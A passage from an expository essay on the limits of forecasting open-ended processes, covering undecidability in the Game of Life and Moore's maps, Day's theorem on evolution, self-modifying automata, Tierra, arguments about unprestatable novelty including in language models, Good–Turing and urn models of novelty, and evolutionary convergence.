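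For any program, someone can therefore build a Life pattern that runs it and destroys itself when the program halts. The pattern then dies out if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could tell which patterns die out would solve the halting problem, so, as Zwirn notes, no such algorithm exists.

No computable cutoff, even one that grows with a pattern's size, can guarantee that every pattern still alive after it will live forever. A pattern called Diehard disappears after 130 steps, and *Conway's Game of Life*, an encyclopedia article, reports that patterns of eight or more cells can take arbitrarily long to die. Take all the patterns that fit in an *n*-by-*n* box and eventually die, and let *L*(*n*) be the longest that any of them lasts. If a computable formula gave a number at least as large as *L*(*n*) for every *n*, anyone could run a pattern for that many steps and know whether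 it would ever die. That would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such formula exists.

Working backwards can be undecidable even over a single step. If copies of one rectangular block fill an infinite grid, the next state is easy to compute, because every copy changes in the same way. But Salo and Törmä (2023) prove in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* that no algorithm can decide, for every such grid, whether any earlier state could have led to it.

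Mathematicians can still prove that some things never happen in Life. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) studied the configurations that remain possible after arbitrarily many steps. They constructed a finite pattern and proved that it and a copy rotated by 90 degrees can each occur in such a configuration, but never both in the same one, however far apart. Every history leading to the first pattern contains a vertical lane of repeating cells that gets longer the further back one goes. For the rotated pattern, the lane is horizontal. If both patterns occurred together, their lanes would cross in the past, and a cell at the crossing would have to be both live and dead. A computer checked two local steps of the argument. The proof rules out infinitely many arrangements, but it depends on special features of a carefully chosen pattern.

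### Undecidability without chaos

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody knows the starting state exactly. Moore showed that long-run questions can stay undecidable even for someone who does.

Moore starts with a standard chaotic system, the horseshoe map, which stretches a region of the plane and folds it back onto itself. Each point that stays in the region forever has an address, a string of 0s and 1s that is infinite in both directions, and each step of the map shifts the string by one place. Forecasting *t* steps ahead takes about *t* digits of the starting address, so small errors soon ruin the forecast. But a forecaster who has the digits only has to look up the right one. Long-run questions are also easy. For example, the points that return to where they started are those with repeating addresses, such as …010101…, and these are easy to list. Moore calls this system chaotic but not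 complex.

His own maps also replace a few digits near the centre of the string before each shift. The old values of those digits determine both the replacements and the direction of the shift. This is enough to imitate a Turing machine, which reads and rewrites symbols on an endless tape as it moves left and right. The point enters a certain region exactly when the machine halts, so whether it ever does is undecidable, even if the point's coordinates are exact fractions. No algorithm can decide in general whether a point's path ever repeats or whether such a map is chaotic.

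In Moore's worked example, nearby points separate more slowly than in a chaotic system, so a small error in the starting state would affect a forecast for a given step less than it does in weather forecasting. Whether something will ever happen can still be undecidable in maps of this type. A system can have slow error growth without decidable long-run behaviour, or the reverse.

Moore also describes how a single particle bouncing between a finite number of curved mirrors could carry out the same computation. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports on later work that found undecidable questions in other physical models. It quotes David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, who calls the resulting limits on human knowledge "inviolable". That is true of the mathematical models, but Moore's construction is hard to apply to real particles because it stores the tape in the digits of the particle's position.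 A machine that uses 100 cells of tape on each side needs coordinates accurate to about one part in 2¹⁰⁰. In a box a metre wide, that is about 10⁻³⁰ metres, a million billion times smaller than a proton, and the slightest vibration would scramble the tape. Moore calls his systems "somewhat contrived" and says only that similar complexity is plausible in, for example, the motion of three bodies under gravity.

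### Day's theorem

DNA doesn't need such precision, because it stores information in discrete letters. Troy Day (2011), in *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an Inherent Limit*, uses this to extend undecidability to evolution. He supposes that biologists have a perfect model, which predicts the exact genetic make-up of the next generation from the present one, and asks whether they could work out which populations evolution will never produce.

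Day distinguishes closed models from open-ended ones. A closed model has finitely many states, so anyone can run it until it repeats and check what occurred. For example, a closed model of influenza might follow a handful of known strains in a limited number of people. In an open-ended model, evolution never revisits a state. Even a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on would meet this weak requirement. In a deterministic model, never revisiting a state is equivalent to visiting infinitely many states.

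The theorem needs a whole number for each possible population. Day assumes a maximum population size but no maximum length for a genome. Someone can list all DNA sequences by length and then alphabetically, number them, and combine the numbers of the individuals into one number for the population. (Day's own recipe, which multiplies powers of primes, gives the sequences C and CA the same number, but the slip is easy to repair and doesn't affect the theorem.) If *E*(*n*) is the code of the population in generation *n*, the model becomes a rule on whole numbers:

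$$E(n+1) = G(E(n)).$$

Let *R* be the set of all codes that the process ever visits. Evolution is progressive, in Day's sense, if there is a computable recoding *c* that gives each state a number of its own and makes the numbers always rise:

$$c(E(n+1)) > c(E(n)) \quad \text{for every } n.$$

The theorem states that an algorithm can decide, for every state *x*, whether *x* is in *R* if and only if evolution is progressive.

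Suppose first that the process is progressive and that, after recoding, it visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. To learn whether it ever visits 50, we can run it until it reaches or passes 50. It goes from 49 to 64 at the eighth step, and since it can only rise, it never visits 50. The same method works for any state, because the codes are whole numbers that rise by at least 1 each time. The process must therefore reach or pass the number *x* within *x* steps.

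Now suppose instead that some algorithm can decide whether the process ever reaches any given state. We can then use it to give each state a new code, taking the states in the order of their old codes. If the process never reaches a state, its new code is the next unused odd number. If the process does reach it, we run the process until the state appears, and the new code is twice the number of that step. For example, if a process visits states 5, 2 and 7 in its first three steps and never visits 1, 3, 4 or 6, then states 5, 2 and 7 get the new codes 2, 4 and 6, and states 1, 3, 4 and 6 get 1, 3, 5 and 7.

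| Old code | When the process reaches it | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 1 |
| 2 | step 2 | 4 |
| 3 | never | 3 |
| 4 | never | 5 |
| 5 | step 1 | 2 |
| 6 | never | 7 |
| 7 | step 3 | 6 |

In the new codes the process visits 2, 4, 6 and so on, which always rises, so it is progressive.

The new code for a visited state is just twice its arrival time. "Progressive" therefore doesn't mean that organisms improve, get larger or become more complex. Day chose a broad definition because the quantity that rises might be one that no biologist has thought of. But he excludes quantities such as entropy, which many populations can share, because evolution could move among those populations indefinitely without changing the quantity.

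Day proves that some processes are not progressive. One example, based on the halting problem, is a process that runs the first program in a numbered list of all programs for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. Whenever a program stops for the first time, the process visits its number. It never visits a number twice, and a fixed rule gives each number from the one before. An algorithm that could decide whether the process ever visits any given number would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. By Day's theorem, no computable recoding can make this process always rise.

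Day's result is closely linked to the work of Gödel, whom the title mentions. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms can prove every truth about whole numbers if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs. Suppose such a system could prove, for each state, either that evolution reaches it or that it never does. A computer could then determine which is true for any state by going through all the proofs until it found the right one, which is impossible when evolution isn't progressive.

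### What the theorem rules out

Day sets several limits on his result. It applies only to states that evolution never reaches. A perfect model still gives the population in any chosen generation, and running it long enough will confirm any state that does occur. The theorem assumes such a model exists, so it doesn't address whether biologists can build one, or forecasts that fail because of poor data or an unexpected volcanic eruption. It also doesn't rule out short-term forecasts, or a theory that answers every question about a limited topic such as drug resistance.

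Inductive forecasts also remain possible. Doctors expect microbes to evolve resistance to a new drug because they have seen it happen many times, without needing to deduce it from a model. Day adds that evolution under drug pressure may be progressive on a local scale, which would help explain why resistance is so predictable.

He is less careful with his main example, whether the 1918 influenza strain will ever cause another pandemic. He writes that even with a perfect model, this kind of question is unanswerable unless influenza evolution is progressive. But the theorem only rules out an algorithm that works for every state, so someone might still find the answer for one strain, as Wiles did for one program.

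Progressive evolution would not guarantee an answer either. Suppose every genome carries a stretch of junk DNA that grows by one letter each generation. This process is progressive, because the length of the junk in a state determines the only generation in which that state could occur. Running the model to that generation shows whether it does. But whether a particular gene ever appears, alongside junk of any length, can still be undecidable, because the rest of the genome could be listing the programs that halt. Day's theorem covers exact states of the whole population, but his own example, the return of the 1918 strain, concerns a set of states, because the strain could return in any of infinitely many populations that differ in their other strains.

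Day argues that forecasts of traits face the same limits as forecasts of genomes, unless there are only finitely many kinds of trait and the present traits alone determine the next ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld's labels for blocks of cells had to meet the same requirement, that the present labels alone determine the next ones.

Day extends the theorem to random evolution by counting a state as reached if it ever has a positive probability. If mutation can turn any genome into any other with some tiny probability, every state counts as reached and the question becomes trivial. Day suggests counting only states whose probability passes some small threshold, but says a result of this kind is still a conjecture.

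### Finite populations

Real populations don't have infinitely many possible states. The smallest of influenza's eight genome segments has about 800 letters, so it has about 4⁸⁰⁰ possible sequences. That number is finite, though Day puts it at roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ times the number of atoms in the universe. Day accepts that all questions about where a finite process goes are therefore formally decidable.

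He gives two replies. The first is that a theory of evolution should not depend on the size of any particular population, just as number theory isn't limited to the numbers people will need to count to. This is reasonable for a theorist, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about one virus.

Day's other reply is to define "effectively infinite". He starts with an infinite process and, for each size *η*, takes a finite version that follows it for *η* steps and then begins to repeat. He counts a question about state *x* as decidable only if some fixed number of computing steps is enough to answer it for every *η*. With a matching change to the definition of a computable recoding, the theorem holds again.

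This isn't persuasive as a claim about a real population, because any one population has a single value of *η*, and running the model until it repeats always takes a finite number of steps. The difficulty returns only if we treat the population as one of an endless series of ever larger ones. That series is also artificial, because a larger population has more mutants and different competition from the start, so it would not follow a smaller one's path and then continue for longer.

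Day's numbers show that nobody could run through every state in practice, but computing time is a separate issue from decidability. *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021), which studies a version of Life played on networks, makes the same distinction. Halting is undecidable in general, but on a finite network simulation will determine whether the system halts, although the number of steps may grow exponentially with the network's size. To show that a finite population is unpredictable in practice, someone would have to prove that no method is much faster than simulation, and nobody has proved this even for rule 110.

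Forecasters also rarely need to know whether something will ever happen. Given a perfect model, it is decidable whether the 1918 strain returns within 10,000 generations, even if the number of possible states is infinite, so Day's theorem doesn't apply to questions with a deadline.

### When adaptation happens

Day's theorem applies to any process on whole numbers, whether or not anything in it adapts. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016), Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil ask whether anyone can compute when evolution will produce adapted organisms. They count an organism as adapted if a short program can compute the relevant facts about its environment, such as where the food is, from the organism's state. The environment may keep changing, and the organisms have to be adapted at infinitely many moments, but not necessarily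 at every moment.

The result depends on how Hernández-Orozco and colleagues measure complexity. The most common measure is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Random strings are the most complex by this measure, and a program that prints every string in order will keep producing more complex ones. The researchers therefore use measures such as sophistication, which counts only the part of a short description that captures structure. A random string and a row of zeros both have low sophistication. They use the term "strong open-ended evolution" for cases where this kind of complexity keeps growing and never falls by much.

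They prove that if the adapted states of a computable system show strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can compute the times at which they occur, or even produce an infinite list of some of those times. Suppose a program could compute the time of the *i*th adapted state from *i*. The system's rules would then give the state itself, so the rules, the program and *i* would together describe it completely. The rules and the program have a fixed length, and infinitely many values of *i* are random and add almost no structure. The complexity of the adapted states would therefore keep falling back to a low level, which contradicts the assumption of strong open-ended evolution.

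The argument depends heavily on the word "strong". Hernández-Orozco and colleagues say it is debatable whether large drops in complexity also occur in interesting processes. If they do, the theorem may not apply to those processes. Their only example of strong open-ended evolution is based on a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in which mutating programs compete to run for as long as possible before stopping. Finding each new state requires solving the halting problem, so the system is not computable and falls outside their theorem. They claim that the biosphere resembles this system because nobody can know in advance whether an organism will keep adapting, only that it has failed once it is extinct. That is an analogy, and they give no example of a computable system that meets the theorem's conditions.

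## Processes whose rules and possibilities change

The rules never change in the Game of Life, Moore's maps or Day's model of evolution, but they seem to change in living things. A cell's genes determine which proteins it makes, and some of those proteins switch genes on and off, so the cell keeps altering the instructions it follows. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, built small automata that also alter the rules they follow, and asked whether they keep producing new behaviour for longer than automata with fixed rules.

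Each system is a ring of three to seven cells, which they call the organism, and an environment that influences it. At every step the organism follows one of Wolfram's 256 rules, but the rule can differ from one step to the next. Adams and colleagues call the organism open-ended if it passes two tests:

- **Unbounded evolution.** The organism's sequence of states, or its sequence of rules, takes more than 2ʷ steps to repeat, where *w* is its number of cells. An isolated ring with a fixed rule can never take longer than 2ʷ.
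- **Innovation.** No isolated ring of the same size could produce the same sequence of states by following any single one of the 256 rules.

A changing rule can put off repetition, because a row that comes up again may lead somewhere else the second time.

They compared three ways of changing the rule. In the state-dependent version, a program counts how often each pattern of three neighbouring cells occurs in the organism and in the environment. The program then flips the rule's outcome for each pattern that is present in the organism and at least as common there as in the environment. In their worked example, only black-white-black qualifies, so rule 30 becomes rule 62. In the external version, the program reads the cells of an eight-cell environment as a binary number and uses that number as the organism's next rule, regardless of the organism's state. In the random version, each of the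 rule's eight outcomes flips with probability one half at every step. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended, which is zero by definition for fixed rules.

| Cells in organism | State-dependent, environment of equal size | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as large | External | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
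| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.0005 |

Random change does worst in larger organisms because once every cell in a ring has the same colour, all the cells have identical neighbours and change together from then on, whatever the rule. All the random runs ended up switching between all black and all white.

Adams and colleagues conclude that only the state-dependent version keeps producing open-ended evolution as systems grow, but the evidence is modest. The external version's environment stayed at eight cells while the organism grew, because a larger environment would have needed a different way of setting the rule. This design made some decline in open-endedness inevitable. When a four-cell organism had an eight-cell environment in both versions, the external version was open-ended in 11.54% of runs, compared with only 2.94%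 for the state-dependent version. The innovation test is also very easy to pass, since more than 99% of the organisms with external or random rule changes passed it. The researchers admit that this may make the test look trivial.

A seven-cell organism also has only 128 possible rows, which anyone could list beforehand, so only the order in which they appear can be new.

### When the whole system is closed

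One objection to calling these systems open-ended is that the program that changes the organism's rule is itself fixed. A complete description of a seven-cell organism and its seven-cell environment needs the organism's row (2⁷ possibilities), its current rule (2⁸) and the environment's row (2⁷), since the environment's rule is also fixed. That makes 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations, so the state-dependent system as a whole must start repeating within that many steps. Adams and colleagues accept this and say that only a part of a system can be open-ended in their sense.

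In this example, widening the model turns changing rules into fixed ones, but whether that helps depends on how much the forecaster can see. Suppose she can observe the organism's row and rule but not its environment. The environment has 128 possible rows and 256 possible rules, which gives 32,768 candidates. Each time the organism's rule changes or stays the same, she can eliminate the candidates that would have had a different effect. After enough steps, she may forecast as well as someone who could see the environment all along. A forecaster who didn't know that the organism and environment together form a closed system would only see rule 30 turn into rule 62 for no apparent reason.

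This works because the hidden part is small and she knows how it acts on the organism. Every extra cell doubles the number of possible rows in the environment. For influenza, the hidden part includes the immune histories of billions of people, and nobody has an exact rule for how those histories alter selection on the virus. Even if a closed description exists, a forecaster can't use it without knowing what it is.

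### Tierra's parasites and three kinds of novelty

Even a fixed and known set of instructions can produce things that nobody has listed under a useful description. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Copying errors produce mutants. Tierra does not score programs, so a program becomes common by copying itself faster than the system deletes it.

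Ray started Tierra with a single program of 80 instructions. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared, too short to contain the code for copying themselves. A program in Tierra finds a routine by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, and it can find the match in a neighbouring program. The short programs were parasites that reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code, and hosts that resisted them later evolved.

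Tierra's language had 32 instructions throughout, so there are 32⁴⁵, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷, possible programs of 45 instructions. Those parasites were among them from the start, but nobody could tell a parasite from the other programs without working out what it would do beside a suitable host.

In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor (2018) sorts novelties by how much an observer has to change their description of the system. He builds on work by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues, who distinguish a model of a system from its meta-model, the concepts from which people can build models. An exploratory novelty fits the existing model, such as a new species with an extra vertebra. An expansive novelty needs a new model but no new concepts. For example, if simulated creatures had only slithered, legs would be an expansive novelty, provided the observer already had the concept of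 moving forward on land. A transformational novelty, such as flight in a world of walking animals, needs a new concept.

Taylor defines novelty relative to a model, so the same novelty can be exploratory under one model and transformational under another. Tierra's parasites are exploratory under a model that covers all strings of instructions, but transformational under one that covers only programs that copy themselves unaided. New clades of H3N2 are exploratory under a model that covers all sequences of the protein, as is every row of Adams's automata under a model that covers all possible rows.

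Banzhaf's group updates the meta-model after each surprise, so a second case of parasitism would not count as transformational. Taylor keeps the original meta-model as the standard, so the second case would still count. Banzhaf's version seems more useful for forecasting, because anyone could put a probability on another parasite after the first one appeared.

Taylor also argues that the more radical novelties, the expansive and transformational ones, depend on a system's building blocks. Arms races, changes to the environment and changes in how genes mutate can keep evolution going, but by themselves only within the same space of possibilities. A part with several properties can spread because of one and later prove useful for another. Physical parts always have many properties. In one experiment Taylor cites, researchers were trying to evolve an electronic oscillator, but one circuit worked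 instead as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers. Instructions in a simulated world usually do only one thing each, which may partly explain why Tierra and similar systems eventually stop producing anything new.

### The argument that no law entails evolution

In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman go further than Taylor. They argue that evolution changes its own space of possibilities in ways that no wider model could have included.

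1. To predict a physical system, someone must first choose its phase space, the set of quantities that matter. For a planet these are position and momentum, and for a gas they are pressure, volume and temperature. Equations of motion and boundary conditions then determine the path through that space, or at least the probabilities.
2. In evolution the quantities that matter are functions, meaning what each part does to keep the organism alive and reproducing.
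3. Nobody can list in advance all the functions that a part might acquire. They depend on future organisms and surroundings, and they have no natural order in which an algorithm could go through them.
4. The phase space of evolution therefore can't be given in advance. Nobody can write equations of motion for quantities that nobody has identified, or specify the future niches that would serve as boundary conditions.
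5. So no law entails the evolution of the biosphere.

Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that lets a fish stay at a given depth without effort. It evolved from the lungs of early fish. Water got into some of these lungs, and a sac holding both air and water could regulate buoyancy, which became a new function. Once swim bladders existed, a worm could evolve to live in them, as adults of *Anguillicola crassus* do in eels. Kauffman calls the set of things one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". The swim bladder added a home for worms to the adjacent possible, although natural selection never favoured the bladder for that reason. Longo and colleagues therefore say that the bladder enabled the worm's evolution but did not cause it.

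Kauffman often uses a screwdriver as his example when arguing for step 3. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, scrape off putty or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Someone can always add another use to the list, and the uses have no inherent order.

The argument depends on the claim that functions can't be listed, not on the phase space being large or growing, or on most possibilities never occurring. Physicists already handle systems in which the number of particles varies, because a new electron has the same known properties as every other electron. Longo and colleagues point out that the universe will never make all the proteins of 200 amino acids, even if every particle in it makes one at each tick of the shortest meaningful unit of time. (They put the time needed at 10³⁹ lifetimes of the universe, but their own assumptions give about 10¹¹⁹.) Yet those proteins are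 easy to list, and Longo and colleagues acknowledge that cooling glass also never reaches most of its possible arrangements, even though its phase space is fixed.

Longo and colleagues assert this claim more than they prove it. Someone could list every English sentence by length and then alphabetically, much as Day listed genomes. The list would include every use of a lung or a screwdriver that anybody will ever describe in English, so in a strict mathematical sense an algorithm can list the uses. As far as anyone knows, though, it can't pick out beforehand the few sentences that will turn out to describe a working organ. Longo and colleagues could reasonably reply that a sentence about hearing would have meant nothing before any animal could hear, but that changes the subject from what an algorithm can list to which concepts an observer has.

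### The fixed physics underneath

Taylor replies instead that the extra space was "always there" in the laws of physics and chemistry, and that a transformational novelty only reveals a gap in the observer's model. If physics gives a probability for every possible arrangement of the atoms in a pond, it also gives one for the set of arrangements that include a fish with a swim bladder, even if no one has thought of swim bladders.

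Longo and colleagues anticipate this and reply that atoms are the wrong level of description, because selection acts on whole organisms. They add that mutations can depend on quantum events that have no cause. Neither point establishes step 5. An uncaused event can still have a definite probability, and they themselves say that Schrödinger's equation determines how quantum probabilities change over time. A law can also entail a fact even if the people using the law have no word for it.

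Still, nobody can calculate organs from atoms, or even pick out the arrangements of atoms that contain a certain organ before having some concept of it. This narrower conclusion is about the limits of forecasters, and it doesn't show that there is no law. The difference matters in practice because people can acquire concepts. If there were no law, a biologist would have nothing to work from, but if there is one, she can use the idea of a buoyancy organ to ask which animals might evolve one.

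### Whether language models are "unprestatable"

Kauffman and two groups of co-authors have applied the argument to AI. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman start from affordances, the opportunities or obstacles that an object presents to someone with a goal. For example, a screwdriver gives someone who wants to paint a way to open the tin. They argue that because nobody can list all such uses in advance, an algorithm can't deal with them, and only organisms can exploit new ones. They conclude that the current algorithmic approach to AI can't produce true general intelligence.

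In *Artificial intelligence*, published in July, Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) apply the distinction to large language models. They accept theoretical and practical limits on predicting what these systems will produce. But they consider a process unprestatable only if it changes the space of possibilities itself in a way nobody could have predicted, as the biosphere and some human art do. They hold that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable, but not unprestatable.

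In one sense, a language model's outputs are prestatable. The model builds them from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs of 1,000 tokens, and anyone could describe that set before the model runs. But the same set contains nearly everything a person could write at that length, so if listing strings is enough to make an output prestatable, human essays are prestatable too. If prestating a text also requires listing its uses and meanings, which nobody can do, then a model's text is as open-ended as a person's. The size of the set therefore can't support the difference that Roli and colleagues want between people and machines. They need a separate claim about organisms, for example that only organisms have goals of their own that make something count as useful.

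*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It finds that agents based on language models can be creative in a functional sense, judged by what they produce, but remain limited in deeper respects that concern the nature of the creator. The functional sense is the one that matters for forecasting what will appear next.

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, are more hopeful about machines. They point out that leading models can give different answers to the same input even without deliberate randomness. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and parallel hardware does the additions in no fixed order. A tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it. Karelin and colleagues connect this variation with open-endedness. It makes outputs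 harder to repeat, but a process can be unrepeatable even when all its possible outcomes are known, as with a coin toss. The variation therefore can't answer the argument of Roli and colleagues, who already accept that the systems are unpredictable.

The argument is less of an obstacle to AI forecasts of evolution or technology than it sounds. Despite its fixed vocabulary, a language model could have produced a correct description of the swim bladder before anyone had seen one. The hard part would have been choosing that description over the vast number of wrong ones, and a human forecaster has the same problem.

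### Probabilities without a complete list

Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction*, a supplement to an article on economic growth, argues that there seems to be no basis for meaningful probabilities if nobody can state all the possible outcomes in advance. We can assign probabilities to a coin toss because we know beforehand that the coin will land heads or tails.

This goes too far, because a forecaster doesn't have to list every possibility to name one. Someone who noticed that a fish with full lungs floats a little higher could have asked whether some descendant would use its lungs mainly for buoyancy. A forecaster can give probabilities to "yes" and "no" without knowing anything about the other organs evolution might produce. As with the technology of 2126, she can put the remaining probability on "something else", but she can't divide it among kinds of outcome she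 hasn't thought of.

Devereaux and Koppl (2024) work out in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* what this means for people who live inside the process they are trying to understand. Economists usually model knowledge with a closed list of possible states of the world. In these models, each person knows which group of states the real one belongs to, and everyone knows how everyone else's groups are drawn. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people in such a model who start with the same probabilities can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current probability for an event, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal.

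Devereaux and Koppl replace the single list with a separate theory for each person, written in that person's own terms and revised whenever something appears that it can't describe. They use "frame relativity" to mean that what an observer inside the system can know never fully matches what is possible. Common knowledge is then impossible in general, and people can agree to disagree. Searching at random or by taste can produce as much knowledge as searching by logic, because logic can only work with possibilities the current theory already includes.

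These results mostly follow from giving each observer a different and incomplete theory, so they are only as convincing as that assumption. The assumption is plausible for technology, where two informed experts could still disagree about the machines of 2126 after a long discussion without either having reasoned badly. But Devereaux and Koppl also claim that possibilities outside a person's knowledge "cannot enter within any estimation". A forecaster can't estimate the probability of each such possibility, but can sometimes estimate their combined probability quite well.

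### Estimating how often something new appears

The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a biologist catches 1,000 insects, and 120 of the species in her sample appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next insect belongs to a species she hasn't yet caught is

$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{120}{1000} = 0.12,$$

where *n* is the number of observations and *N*₁ is the number of species seen once. She doesn't need to know which species are missing, or how many there are.

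To see why this works, pick one of the 1,000 insects at random and pretend that it was the last one caught. It would have been new at that point only if its species appears nowhere else in the sample. That is true of 120 of the insects, so the chance is 12%. The algebra gives the same result. If species *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of all insects, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

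Each term on the right is the chance that the *n*th insect belongs to species *i* and that none of the first *n* − 1 did. Their sum is the chance that the *n*th insect belongs to a new species.

The estimate gives a forecaster a probability for "something else", but it requires the observations to be independent and each species' share to stay the same. It is a forecast for the next insect caught, and may be badly wrong for one caught a year later in a different forest. It also assumes that the missing species already exist, whereas in an open-ended process, one novelty can create the conditions for the next.

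Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, built a simple model of this, based on Kauffman's adjacent possible. An urn starts with a few balls, all of different colours. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with *ρ* more balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. If the colour has never been drawn before, the person also adds *ν* + 1 balls of different colours, all new to the urn.

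Each discovery uses up one undrawn colour and adds *ν* + 1, for a net gain of *ν*. After *t* draws that have revealed *D* different colours, the urn therefore holds about *νD* balls of undrawn colours. If *ν* is smaller than *ρ*, discoveries become rare enough that the total number of balls is about *ρt*. The chance that the next draw is new, which is also the rate at which *D* grows, is then

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \approx \frac{\nu D}{\rho t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \propto t^{\nu/\rho}.$$

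With *ν* = 1 and *ρ* = 2, the number of colours grows as the square root of the number of draws. Between the thousandth and the millionth draw, it increases by a factor of about 32, while the chance that a draw produces a new colour falls by the same factor. If *ν* is larger than *ρ*, new colours keep appearing at a constant rate.

The triggering makes a large difference. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with an older urn, which Fred Hoppe proposed to describe mutations that are neither helpful nor harmful. New colours keep appearing in Hoppe's urn, but finding one doesn't trigger others. The number of colours therefore grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws, doubling between the thousandth draw and the millionth.

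Triggering also makes the Good–Turing estimate inaccurate. With *ν* = 1 and *ρ* = 2, about a quarter of the colours seen so far will have come up exactly once in the long run. The estimated chance that the next draw is a new colour is therefore *D*/4*t*, but the true chance is *D*/2*t*, twice as high. The estimate treats a random observation as if it came last, which is valid only if the order of the observations doesn't matter. Here the order matters because each discovery changes what can come up later. A forecaster who suspects triggering should fit the growth of *D* over time instead of relying on a single count.

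Tria and colleagues compared their model with records of words in texts, songs played online, tags on web pages and edits to Wikipedia. The number of different items grew roughly as a power of the total number of items, as the model predicts. This is good evidence that a process can keep enlarging its own possibilities and still follow a simple statistical law. Longo and colleagues' argument might lead one to doubt that. But a song that is new to a listener already exists in the catalogue, so most of these novelties are less radical than the swim bladder. The model also keeps *ν* and *ρ* fixed. An invention that made all later inventions easier would raise *ν*, and a forecaster who had fitted the model to the earlier record would then expect too little novelty.

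The basic urn model specifies only that a new colour differs from all the others, so it can't help anyone guess what that colour will be. *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) describes a version with "semantic" triggering, in which successive draws tend to be related, as they are in the data. The latest discovery is then a clue only to the subject of the next one.

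## How far biological evolution has been predicted

Biologists have long argued about whether anyone could have forecast which new things evolution would produce, and not only how often they would appear. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding "life's tape", erasing everything that had happened and letting evolution run again. He thought any replay would go "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*).

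Gould's reason was contingency, meaning that the final result depends on everything that came before it, so a major change at any step would have altered it. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* gives his full definition. His main example was the animals of the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) explains that the Cambrian had a wide variety of body plans, that only a few survived, and that Gould saw no sign that the survivors were better built than the rest. If conditions had been slightly different, the small swimming animal *Pikaia* might have died out, leaving a world without vertebrates.

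Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris (2010), argues in *Evolution* that the products of evolution are "remarkably predictable". His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. The frogs of Madagascar and Asia both include burrowing, tree-dwelling and torrent-dwelling forms. Asia has no counterpart to Madagascar's poisonous mantellids, but the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics closely resemble them. Among the theropods, the dinosaurs from which birds descend, flight evolved at least twice and perhaps four times. Some earlier reptiles looked so much like dinosaurs that palaeontologists misidentified them. Conway Morris concludes that something very like a dinosaur was always likely to evolve.

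Gould and Conway Morris disagree partly because they describe outcomes at different levels of detail. Suppose a replay of evolution produced no *Tyrannosaurus* but produced some other large, two-legged predator. Gould could call that a different history, while Conway Morris could call it the same result. But part of their disagreement would remain even if they used the same level of detail, because Gould doubted that a replay would produce vertebrates, and Conway Morris suspects that each major step in the history of life was very probable.

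Convergence is weaker evidence for this larger claim. The frogs all started with a frog's body, and the dinosaurs and their lookalikes were both reptiles, so these cases show what tends to happen after a body plan exists. Conway Morris acknowledges that even if birds were likely given theropods, we would still need to know how likely theropods were, and their ancestors before them. He also admits that the origins of most major groups are still obscure.

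Lists of convergent traits also leave out the lineages that never evolved them. Orgogozo reports that at least 49 animal lineages separately evolved organs that detect light, but nobody has counted the lineages that could have used such an organ and never evolved one. She adds that biologists usually notice a shared trait first and then look for a shared environment to explain it. The snow flea is dark even though it lives on the surface of snow, where white fur in other animals looks like an obvious case of camouflage.

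Even a reliable pattern of convergence gives only a conditional forecast. George McGhee, who has catalogued many cases, predicts that any large, fast swimmers under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa will have streamlined bodies like those of sharks and porpoises. That seems likely, but we can't infer from it whether such swimmers exist. Similarly, anyone using convergence to forecast evolution on Earth first has to forecast the environment.

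### Replays in the laboratory

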